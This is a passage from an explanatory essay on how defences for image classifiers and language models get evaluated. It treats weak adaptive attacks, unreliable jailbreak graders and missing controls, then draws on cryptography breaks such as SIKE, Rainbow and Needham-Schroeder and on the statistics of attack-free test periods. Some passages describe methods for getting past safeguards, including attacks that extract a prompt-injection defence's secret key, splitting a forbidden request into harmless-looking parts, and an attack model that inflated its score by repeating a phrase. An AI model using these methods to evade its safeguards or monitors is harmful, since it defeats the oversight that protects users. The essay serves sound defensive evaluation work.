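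The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives the counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. This defence shows none of the five signs. In one experiment on 100 categories of photographs, an adversarially trained network had 50.9% accuracy under a standard attack, and adding the noise seemed to raise this to 60.6%. Popovic and colleagues then averaged the slope over 25 random draws of the noise, and accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the checklist, but don't claim that it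 would catch every remaining case.

### Attacks that did not fit the defence

Many of the adaptive attacks that inventors ran on their own image defences weren't really tailored to them. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without considering how the new defence differed. They suspect attack papers are partly responsible, because these papers usually present the final attack without the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it.

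A tester can also give an attack the wrong objective. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector. Let w be how much higher the classifier scores a wrong label than the right one, and d how strongly the detector rejects the picture. The attack succeeds only if w is above zero and d is exactly zero, but the tester chooses to maximise w − d. One altered picture has w = 9 and d = 3, a total of 6. Another has w = 2 and d = 0, a total of 2. The search selects the first, which the detector rejects, over the second, which would have worked. More computing power wouldn't help, because even a perfect search would choose the wrong picture.

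The tester can catch this by checking whether the best possible score would always mean a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations failed this check. They also advise testers to start with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence, and to complicate it only if it fails. Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, though no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

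According to Nasr and colleagues, language-model researchers typically test a defence by reusing a fixed list of old attacks or running a general-purpose attack program, without adapting the attacks to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

### Searches that stopped too soon

An attack that would succeed after 1,000 steps looks like a failure if the tester stops after 100, and few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps and continuing until the curve flattens. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed. The success rate of white-box attacks on common image collections usually levels off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and some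 white-box attacks have needed a million steps.

But a flat curve doesn't always mean that the search has finished. In the rounding example, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 changes nothing. Nasr and colleagues saw a less obvious case when they trained an attack model against DataSentinel. Its scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked, and it then improved very quickly. A tester who doubled a small budget early on might have seen no improvement and stopped. The doubling check is useful when progress is gradual, but a search that hasn't yet had a partial success needs a different method or a better starting point. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points for image attacks.

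### Training and testing on the same attacks

Adversarial training changes a network until a particular attack stops working. The attack may fail because the network has become more robust, or because training has distorted the slope that the attack follows. Testing with the same attack can't show which happened. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is true even of the strongest attack available before training, because it probably isn't the strongest against a network that has learned to resist it.

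Testing with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, can miss weaknesses. A weak form of adversarial training can make a network almost immune to this attack by masking the gradient. A long list of test attacks may also miss weaknesses, since some of the attacks are nearly the same. For example, the Basic Iterative Method and projected gradient descent differ mainly in whether the search starts from a random point.

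The remedy is to test with a substantially different kind of attack that played no part in building the defence. Google did something like this when it tested Gemini 2.5 on calendar events after training it on emails.

### Secrets that an attacker can learn or ignore

A defence may legitimately depend on a secret, as a cipher depends on its key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

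Suppose a defender adds the same secret numbers to every output of a classifier. For one query, the classifier would normally return 0.7 and 0.3, but the user sees 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker who knows the normal output can subtract it from what the user sees and recover the secret numbers, 0.2 and −0.2, from that one query. Fresh random numbers for each query would meet both conditions, because knowing one set doesn't reveal the next.

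A defence that meets these conditions may still be insecure, because the attacker may not need the secret. Guo and colleagues thought that hiding their random choices from the attacker was "particularly crucial", but Athalye and colleagues found altered pictures that worked for most of the choices without learning them in advance. DataSentinel's key was also random and replaceable, yet an attacker who never saw it could get the model to repeat it. Testers should therefore ask what an attacker could do without the secret, as well as how an attacker might learn it.

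### Graders that miscount

Researchers have to determine whether each attack succeeded. This is easy for image classifiers, because the label is either right or wrong. For jailbreaks, researchers usually use another language model or a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such graders with human majority votes on 596 model responses. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. For three general language models, between 81% and 94% of flagged responses were harmful, but the models flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses.

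These differences can make the same defence look weak or nearly perfect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, and the graders perform as they did for Gao. The dedicated classifier would flag about 35% of the responses as successful attacks. The language model with the highest recall would flag between 21% and 24%, and the one with the lowest would flag about 2%.

Gao recommends reporting precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, and correcting the success rate for precision. This correction removes false alarms but not missed successes. In the example, the worst grader's corrected rate would be 1.8%, far below the true rate of 30%. Dividing 1.8% by the grader's recall of 0.06 would recover the true rate, provided the labelled sample resembles the responses in the test.

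*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's answers become less reliable on another's, and that attacks can produce distorted text that is harder to grade. A human-labelled sample for checking a grader therefore needs to include the defended model's answers under the attacks used in the test.

Some scoring errors make an attack look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues' attack model learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to repeat it too, so the higher score showed very little about the defence. Other errors favour the defender. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the grader, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will then get a nearly perfect score.

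### Tests without controls

A control is a case where the tester already knows what should happen. Carlini and colleagues recommend running each attack on a similar model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, it is probably broken. For a randomised defence, the tester can fix the random choices, check that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness. The tester can also try a new attack on a deliberately weakened model.

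Techniques for inspecting a model need the opposite kind of control, a case where there is nothing to find. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. A developer might use them to check whether a model relies on a tumour or on a hospital's label on the scan. People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained its reasoning should have changed. Maps from Gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely did.

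In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the random labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Some of its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A person who saw a neat outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird, even though the outline came mostly from the picture.

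Visual similarity could also mislead. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But each pixel in these maps also has a sign showing whether it counted for or against the answer, and these signs changed almost immediately. A numerical comparison detected the change when it included the signs, but often missed it otherwise.

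*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged one of these controls, finding that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures used. When the test pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed. This weakens the case for rejecting Guided BackProp in general, but the original test still shows that a convincing map isn't enough evidence that a method explains the model.

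A similar problem has appeared in newer tools. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into simpler features, which another model can try to describe in words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained models and to models with random weights, and in many settings the standard quality scores were similar. A developer who used these scores to decide whether an audit had explained a model could therefore get a good result from a model that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results against a random model.

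### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made adversarial testing harder. In the standard image test, by contrast, researchers can define the attacker's goal and limits exactly, and automated searches find better attacks than people do.

A jailbreak has no such definition of success. Reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Testers also have to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded when the model only repeats a harmful passage that the user supplied, which gives the user nothing new. The attacker's text has no natural limit either, and some attackers can retrain the model.

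Several of the warning signs for gradient masking are therefore of little use. Testers can't check whether success rises with the size of the permitted change if there is no agreed size. A black-box attack may also beat a white-box attack only because gradient attacks work poorly on text. Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack on RPO, for instance, did slightly worse than their black-box attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

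Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their argument, including that the image test was tidy because it was artificial, and that researchers are now studying the attacks people really use. This is fair, since few real attackers would limit themselves to invisible changes. The reply explains why evaluation has become harder, but it doesn't make the results more reliable. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding should work on narrower problems that they can define precisely, while others continue to demonstrate real attacks.

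An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. This weakens the argument that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures because a model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but say that the improvement is mostly in average cases and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

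Their argument applies less strongly to some prompt injections. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an email, a tester can check whether it sent the email, and doesn't need a language model to judge the result. Finding the strongest attack is still hard, but the tester can count successes accurately.

### Who benefits from finding the flaw?

Most of these checks take much less work than developing a new defence. Inventors probably skip them partly because they have spent months trying to make the defence work. Carlini and colleagues say that inventors then have to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't.

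Ordinary debugging makes weaknesses easier to miss, because even an honest researcher will tend to find more of the mistakes that make the defence look bad. If a mistake in the defence's code lowers its accuracy, the inventor sees a disappointing number and looks for the cause. A mistake that stops the attack from working is easier to overlook, because it produces the number the inventor hoped for.

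Reviewers may add to the problem by preferring papers with very low attack success rates, although the evidence for this is indirect. Modest results can be published, since ICLR accepted Na and colleagues' defence despite its low claimed accuracy. But an inventor who overlooks a devastating attack has an impressive result to submit, and finding the attack first may leave them with no defence to publish.

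Outsiders also seem to have less reason to break a defence than to propose one. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. This suggests that many defences never get a serious independent test, although one re-evaluation paper can cover a dozen defences. The ratio doesn't prove that attack papers earn less credit.

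Part of the explanation is that outside testing takes a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Only four of the nine had complete source code available. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they studied. But an outside team still has to choose a defence, understand it and spend weeks on an attack that may fail, while the defence's inventors can publish without waiting for anyone to try.

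## What can be learned from cryptography's years of public attack?

Cryptographers use public competitions to give outsiders a reason to attack new designs. Since 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several encryption standards this way, with entrants trying to break one another's work. Some designs failed only after many years, and the reasons can help people decide how long to test an AI safety technique.

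### How a competition works

NIST publishes an open call listing what a design must do. Anyone may enter, but entrants must disclose the whole design. Cryptographers, including rival entrants, then attack the entries for a year or so. NIST drops the weaker ones, puts the rest through another round, and eventually standardizes one or more of them.

The competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher now used almost everywhere, became the model for later ones. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency announced the project in January 1997, called for designs that September and presented fifteen candidates in August 1998. After a first round of public comment, it kept five. The finalists' designers attended a conference in April 2000 to discuss the attacks on their work, and that October NIST chose Rijndael, which became the standard in November 2001. By then the public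 analysis of the candidates filled more than 800 pages on NIST's website.

The next competition was for SHA-3, a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. NIST received 64 entries in October 2008 and cut them to 51, then 14, then five. It gave the public eighteen months to examine the five finalists before choosing Keccak in October 2012.

In a third competition, NIST sought methods that would withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption. It received 82 entries in November 2017 and accepted 69, then took 26 into the second round and 15 into the third. In July 2022 it selected four and kept four others for further study, according to its *Third Round Status Report*. A supplementary competition for digital signatures began with 50 entries in June 2023, and nine of them reached the third round in 2026.

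Each of the first three competitions took about five years. At least two (SIKE and Rainbow) of the fifteen designs in the third round of the post-quantum competition later turned out to be badly broken.

### SIKE

SIKE let two people agree on a secret key over a public line. It was based on SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round, and on 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released an attack that recovered the secret key. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports that the attack took about 62 minutes on a single processor core for the weakest version of SIKE and 20 hours 37 minutes for the strongest.

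Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains the scheme as a pair of secret walks through an enormous network. Each location in the network is an elliptic curve, a type of equation that cryptographers already used widely. Alice and Bob start at the same curve, and each publishes only the curve where their walk ended. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which serves as the key.

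For the second walk to work, Alice and Bob also have to publish where their first walks sent certain points on the starting curve. An attacker therefore has this information as well as each walk's start and end. SIKE's security depended on the assumption that the extra information didn't make the walks much easier to reconstruct.

Castryck and Decru used the extra points to check a guess about a small part of the walk. They combined two curves into a more complicated surface and followed a chain of steps. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the surface splits into two curves again at the end if the guess is right. This almost never happens for a wrong guess.

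Checking the key in pieces takes far fewer guesses than checking it whole. In the strongest version of SIKE, Bob's key consists of 239 digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are about 10¹¹⁴ possible keys. The attacker has to guess the first six digits together, which gives 729 possibilities, but can then find the other 233 almost one at a time, with three possibilities each, for a total of about 1,400 guesses at most. Finding the first six digits took about 14 of the 20.6 hours.

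Researchers had known about the extra points for years. *On the Security of Supersingular Isogeny Cryptosystems* (Galbraith et al., 2016) showed that an attacker who sent false points could learn a reused key one bit at a time. The paper described such systems as unbroken and possibly secure, but still in need of a lot of research. A later attack worked on versions with unusual settings.

Kutas and Petit (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on ‘SIDH-like’ cryptosystems*, observed that most of the analysis listed on SIKE's website dealt only with the "pure" problem of finding a walk between two known curves. SIKE could fail even if that problem was hard. They also surveyed the attacks that used the extra points and concluded, weeks before SIKE was broken, that none affected it.

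The necessary mathematics also came from an area that few cryptographers knew. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this type of cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces used in the attack, told Quanta Magazine that she hadn't thought of combining them. Decru got the idea from a failed attempt to extend another cryptographic method. Once he and Castryck found Kani's theorem, they had the attack in a day or two. Most of the difficulty lay in noticing that the theorem applied, so the eleven years before the break are weak evidence of how hard the attack was to carry out.

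### Rainbow

Rainbow was a method for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the owner of a particular key. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed it in 2005, and it was one of three signature finalists in the post-quantum competition. In February 2022, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) presented an attack that recovered the secret key of the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours.

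A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations with many unknowns. Forging a signature means solving them, which should be very hard without knowing the hidden structure that the owner built into them. The version Beullens broke had 64 equations in 96 unknowns. In his attack, the attacker picks random values, derives 64 linear equations from them, and uses these to eliminate unknowns. This leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns, which took 3 hours 32 minutes to solve per try. A try works when part of the secret key satisfies both the original and the new equations, which happens about one time in fifteen.

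The version in the final round was larger, and Beullens estimated that attacking it would take about 256 (2⁸) times as much work. That is roughly a year and a half on one laptop, and less on several, since they can try different values at the same time.

Rainbow's designers had chosen its size by estimating how much computation the known attacks would take. That choice relied on nobody finding a much better attack. One was found, and the estimate for the smallest version of Rainbow in the final round fell from 2¹²⁷ basic operations to 2⁶⁹.

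Rainbow had been public for almost seventeen years, but researchers hadn't been attacking it that whole time. Beullens says that the work was active in the early 2000s and seemed to have stabilised after 2008, until NIST's competition gave people a reason to return to it. Progress then came quickly. One team found a much faster way to solve a related problem. Another showed that an existing attack needed less computation than people had assumed, and Rainbow's designers enlarged the scheme slightly. During the third round, Beullens cut the computation needed for the best attack on the smallest version by a factor of about a million. The designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements, but Beullens's next attack broke it.

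Rainbow's quiet years mostly reflected a lack of interest, though an observer in 2015 might have taken them as evidence that the scheme was secure. The repeated improvements in attacks after 2017 were a better guide to its security, even though none of the earlier ones was enough to break it.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

The third failure involved no difficult mathematics. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two people on a network can confirm each other's identity. Everyone has a public key, which others use to lock messages that only its owner can open. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, describes the protocol's three essential messages:

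1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, locked for Bob.
2. Bob returns her number along with one of his own, locked for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, locked for Bob.

Only Bob could have opened the first message and only Alice the second, so each concludes that they are talking to the other.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that Bob may be wrong about who he is talking to. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Ivan, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Ivan opens her first message, locks the contents for Bob and sends them on in Alice's name. Bob replies with both numbers, locked for Alice. Ivan can't open this reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who is expecting a message of this form from him. She opens it and sends Bob's number back to Ivan. Ivan passes the number to Bob, who now believes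 that Ivan is Alice. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

The encryption works throughout. The failure came from assuming that an attacker would be an outsider whom Alice would never choose to contact. Lowe corrected this by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice would then see that the reply supposedly from Ivan had come from Bob, and would stop.

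It took seventeen years for anyone to publish this attack, although the protocol has only three short messages. One reason may be that a published proof had convinced people the protocol was secure. Lowe calls that proof incorrect in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*.

Lowe used a program, FDR, that checks every sequence of events in a small system. He described Alice, Bob and the most capable intruder he could define, which could intercept messages, replay them, forge new ones from what it had learned, and take part as an ordinary user. The program searched for any sequence in which Bob accepted a conversation that Alice hadn't started with him, and it found the attack. It found none on the corrected protocol. Lowe then proved by hand that if an attack existed on a system of any size, one would also exist on the small system.

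### What made the waiting informative

These cases show that years of public attack can miss a serious flaw. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because they are well known for having failed late. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full AES cipher in the quarter century since NIST chose it. People learned more about AES from a long period of attack than they would learn about most AI safeguards in the same number of years, for several reasons.

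Cryptographers can usually agree on whether an attack works. When Castryck and Decru published their program, anyone could run it and check that it returned the right key. Cryptographers also have accepted ways to describe partial progress. *The SHA-3 Zoo*, TU Graz's public register of attacks on the SHA-3 entries, grades each attack on a scale from very theoretical to practical. Agreement isn't always complete. In the argument over Rainbow's remaining strength, the two sides disputed how much computation an attack would take, but not what would count as a successful attack.

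Full disclosure saved attackers from working out the design first and let them build on one another's results. To attack the larger versions of Rainbow, Beullens combined his new idea with his own earlier attack, which used another team's method.

The attackers were experts with something to gain. An entrant who broke a rival's design removed a competitor, and any cryptographer could make a reputation by breaking a finalist. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a small version of SIKE. Sutherland (2022) notes in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the new attack solved it in less than five minutes. The prize may have attracted attention to SIKE, but the attack grew out of work with a different aim, so money alone doesn't ensure that someone able to break a design will examine it.

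Finally, the designs stayed mostly the same. Entrants could adjust them between rounds, but SIDH in 2022 was recognisably the same scheme as in 2011, so a late idea for attacking it still applied.

The competition also had schemes tested before people relied on them. Researchers broke SIKE and Rainbow before NIST had recommended either for use. Jao was surprised and disappointed by the attack on his scheme, SIKE, but told Quanta Magazine that "at least it got broken now".

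### Do proofs reduce the need for attack?

Cryptographers have argued for decades about whether proving a scheme secure makes years of attack on it unnecessary. Their proofs usually show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard, such as factoring a very large number. The proof therefore shows that the scheme is secure only if that problem is hard.

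In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that security proofs are often misleading and that mathematical theorems often have limited relevance to real security. One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it with a security argument in 1994, and it became widely used. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the argument had a gap. Other researchers soon found a valid proof for the most common version, so the method survived, but people had trusted it for seven years partly because of a flawed argument.

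Koblitz and Menezes also objected to proofs with weak numerical guarantees. Suppose a proof shows that an attacker who breaks the scheme could solve the hard problem with 2⁴⁰ times as much work. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof is correct but guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their critique had basic philosophical flaws and rested on a misunderstanding of what theoretical research had achieved. Defenders of proofs generally accept that a proof is conditional. They argue that it requires an exact definition of security and rules out every attack that fits the definition unless the underlying problem is easy. Testing can't rule out attacks that nobody tried.

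The failures above give some support to both sides. The incorrect proof of the Needham-Schroeder protocol probably did harm by discouraging people from looking for an attack. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) says that even the proofs of Lowe's corrected version idealised encryption without justification, and it supplies a proof that justifies the idealisation.

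SIKE better supports the defenders of security proofs. Its designers had added a standard, proven method to stop attackers from learning a key by sending false points. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE by solving the underlying problem, which everyone had assumed to be hard, rather than by defeating that method. A careful reader could have seen from the scheme's design that this was the problem to attack, although most researchers worked on the pure version of it instead. Proofs can therefore reduce testing by showing where a scheme might still fail, but somebody has to test the assumptions that remain.

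### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A developer would face at least four problems in copying cryptography's whole arrangement, which would mean publishing a safety technique, letting rivals attack it for five years, and relying on it if it survives.

The first is that "harmful" has no exact definition. This makes jailbreaks hard to count and limits what researchers can prove. They can prove that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter a classifier's label, but they can't prove that a model never gives a harmful answer until somebody defines "harmful answer".

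AI models also change within months, so a five-year test would mostly cover models that nobody uses any more. This matters less if the attack methods still work. Google's old attack prompts mostly failed against Gemini 2.5, for example, but its team then tuned new ones that worked much better, so the knowledge of how to make attacks outlasted the particular prompts. Even so, while AES has not changed since 2001, each new AI model is different, and one model's record of withstanding attacks is weak evidence about the next.

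A third difference is that AI safeguards don't depend on an accepted hard problem, as some encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers. This weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because nobody has reduced the security of AES to such a problem either. People trust AES largely because skilled attackers have studied it for so long without breaking it. But cryptographers have also learned from many earlier ciphers which design features resist attack. AI researchers have far fewer surviving defences to learn from, so they can't yet say with much confidence what a strong one looks like.

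Partial protection is also more useful in AI than in cryptography. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken because an attack takes much less work than the cipher's designers claimed, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. They can be this strict because they usually have a good alternative. NIST said that any of the five AES finalists could have provided the security it needed. A company with a chatbot may have no filter that withstands every attack, so it may reasonably keep using a broken one as long as it doesn't rely on it.

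Disclosing attacks may also be more dangerous in AI than in cryptography. Publishing the attack on SIKE did little harm because hardly anyone depended on the scheme. If a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak for a model that millions of people can use, others can copy it before the company responds. Telling the company privately first reduces this risk but delays other researchers who might have built on the attack.

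### The habits that carry over

These differences mostly affect what a developer can conclude when attacks fail, and matter much less when an attack succeeds. If a stranger gets an assistant to email out a user's passport number, the safeguard has failed, however harm is defined and whether or not the safeguard rests on a hard mathematical problem. So cryptography's practices for finding flaws can be useful to AI developers even though its guarantees aren't available to them.

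One habit to learn from cryptography is to list everything a system reveals and ask what an attacker could do with each item. SIKE's extra points were public from the beginning, but most researchers studied a simpler problem that left them out. Someone testing an AI filter can make the same mistake by studying only its text answers when the interface also returns probabilities or a different error message for each type of blocked request.

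Lowe's attack suggests that testers should also give the attacker an ordinary account. An assistant may treat messages from registered customers or approved software as safe because they come from inside the system. The tester should assume that one of those customers is an attacker who can take a message he can't read or use himself and pass it to someone who can.

Rainbow's history is a reason to record attacks that only partly succeed. Suppose the best attack on a monitor needed a million attempts last year and needs 10,000 this year. The monitor may still meet its target, as Rainbow's designers said of their scheme after Beullens's first attack. But the developer should expect the number to fall again, and should be slower to rely on the monitor than if several capable teams had tried for a year and made no progress.

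## What does a period without a successful attack prove?

Suppose 25 people each spend 40 hours attacking a new safeguard and none of them succeeds. The developer wants to use these 1,000 hours of failed attacks to estimate how often attackers will succeed after release. Simple algebra gives a rough answer if we assume that every hour of attack has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. This assumption usually makes the safeguard look more secure than it is, but the results are discouraging even so.

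### The rule of three

Let r be the chance that an hour of testing produces a successful attack. The chance of n hours without one is then (1 − r)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for the filter that stopped 99.9% of harmful requests. If r were 1%, the chance of 1,000 hours without a successful attack would be about one in 23,000, so the developer can dismiss a rate that high. If r were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%, so the same result would not be surprising.

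Statisticians often rule out any break rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. If the rate is r per hour, the chance of n clean hours is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Since e is about 2.718, e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean hours, the bound is 0.003 breaks per hour, or about one every 333 hours.

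If the developer releases the safeguard and the public spends 10,000 hours attacking it, a rate of 0.003 breaks per hour would produce 30 breaks. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the week without a successful attack can't rule out 30.

The problem is worse because a single break may be enough to cause the harm. A safeguard that attackers break once in 10,000 hours on average has a 90% chance of passing the 1,000-hour test and a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 hours of public attack. To lower the upper bound on the expected number of breaks in those public hours to 0.1, the developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a break, thirty times the hours of public attack.

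Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the result can make the side effect seem more common than it is. A trial of 30 patients gives an upper bound of 10% even for a harmless drug, because a trial that small can't rule out frequencies below 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

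A test of a safeguard also proves less if the grader misses successful attacks. If the grader recognises only a fraction d of them, the upper bound on the success rate after n attempts with no recorded success rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). For the general language models that Gao tested as graders, d ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. After 1,000 attempts with no recorded success, the upper bound would be between about 0.5% and 5% with those graders, compared with 0.3% for a perfect grader.

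### The chance of another clean spell

A developer may prefer to know the chance that the next s hours will also pass without a successful attack. Calculating it requires a prior, a starting belief about the break rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did this calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for software that controls aircraft, railways and industrial plants.

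Call the break rate λ, and suppose an observer starts by giving every possible λ the same weight. A system with rate λ gets through t hours without a break with probability e^(−λt). After t clean hours the observer therefore gives each rate the weight e^(−λt), so high rates now count for very little. If we plot these weights against λ, the area under the curve is 1/t. Getting through a further s hours means t + s clean hours in all, and the area under that curve is 1/(t + s). The chance of surviving the extra hours is the second area divided by the first:

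[1/(t + s)] ÷ [1/t] = t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a successful attack, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 1/2. The chance of another 10,000 hours without one is 1,000/11,000, or 1/11, so a developer who expects that many hours of public attack should expect at least one to succeed.

Nobody really starts by giving every rate equal weight. That would make a rate between 100 and 101 breaks an hour as likely as one between 0 and 1, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call this prior "rather unrealistic". Their general formula allows an observer to favour low rates. For example, weighting each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ raises the chance of no break from 1/11 to its square root, about 30%, which still leaves a 70% chance of a break.

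A strong enough prior can justify almost any confidence, but then the test adds very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer has tested a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The engineer would have to be 46% confident of this million-hour run before the test, which would then raise that confidence by only four percentage points.

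Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a flight system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

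Few people would hold a chatbot's filter to such a high standard, but the same arithmetic applies at lower ones. Without other evidence, a test period with no successful attack supports confidence about a future period of roughly the same length. A developer who wants to claim much more needs another reason, such as a design that rules out whole classes of attack.

Computers have since become much faster, which helps when a program can do the testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after twenty years and found that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubts were now about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which results were correct. Unreliable graders create the same problem for automated attacks on AI models.

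### When there are many flaws

So far we have assumed that the safeguard has a single break rate. In practice it may have many flaws, some much easier to find than others, and the developer will fix the ones that testers find. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how bad the remaining flaws could be.

If attackers come across a flaw λ times an hour on average, the chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−λt). A flaw that is still there adds λ to the future break rate, so its expected contribution is λ·e^(−λt). The table shows this for three flaws after 3,000 hours of testing.

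| Average time to find the flaw | Chance it is still there | Expected breaks per hour from it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 0.005% | 0.00000015 |
| 3,000 hours | 37% | 0.00012 |
| 30,000 hours | 90% | 0.00003 |

Testers have almost certainly found the easy flaw, and attackers will rarely come across the very hard one. The worst flaw is somewhere between them. To find it exactly, we need the slope of λ·e^(−λt) as λ changes, which is (1 − λt)·e^(−λt). The slope is zero at the top of the curve, where λ = 1/t. Putting this value back into λ·e^(−λt) gives 1/(e·t), the most that any flaw can contribute on average. If the safeguard started with N flaws, its expected break rate after t hours of testing and repair is at most

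N/(e·t)

With N = 20 and t = 3,000, this is 20/(2.718 × 3,000), or about 0.0025 per hour, which means one break every 408 hours. The worst case occurs when each of the 20 flaws takes 3,000 hours to find on average. Testers would then have found about 13 of them, leaving about seven for attackers to find. To increase the time between breaks tenfold, to 4,080 hours, the developer would have to test for 30,000 hours.

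The developer can calculate this bound before testing begins, because it depends only on N and t. But somebody has to estimate N, perhaps by planting known flaws or comparing what two teams find. If the safeguard really has 200 flaws, the bound after 3,000 hours of testing is one break every 41 hours. If testers find nothing in those 3,000 hours, the developer can instead use the rule of three, which doesn't need N and gives a tighter bound of one break every 1,000 hours.

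Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that the pattern of use stays the same, that engineers fix every fault as soon as it appears, and that a fix doesn't affect the other faults. They compared their bound with records from real software. In one telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum given by the bound. That average also dropped after long periods of use, apparently because people at new sites used the switches differently.

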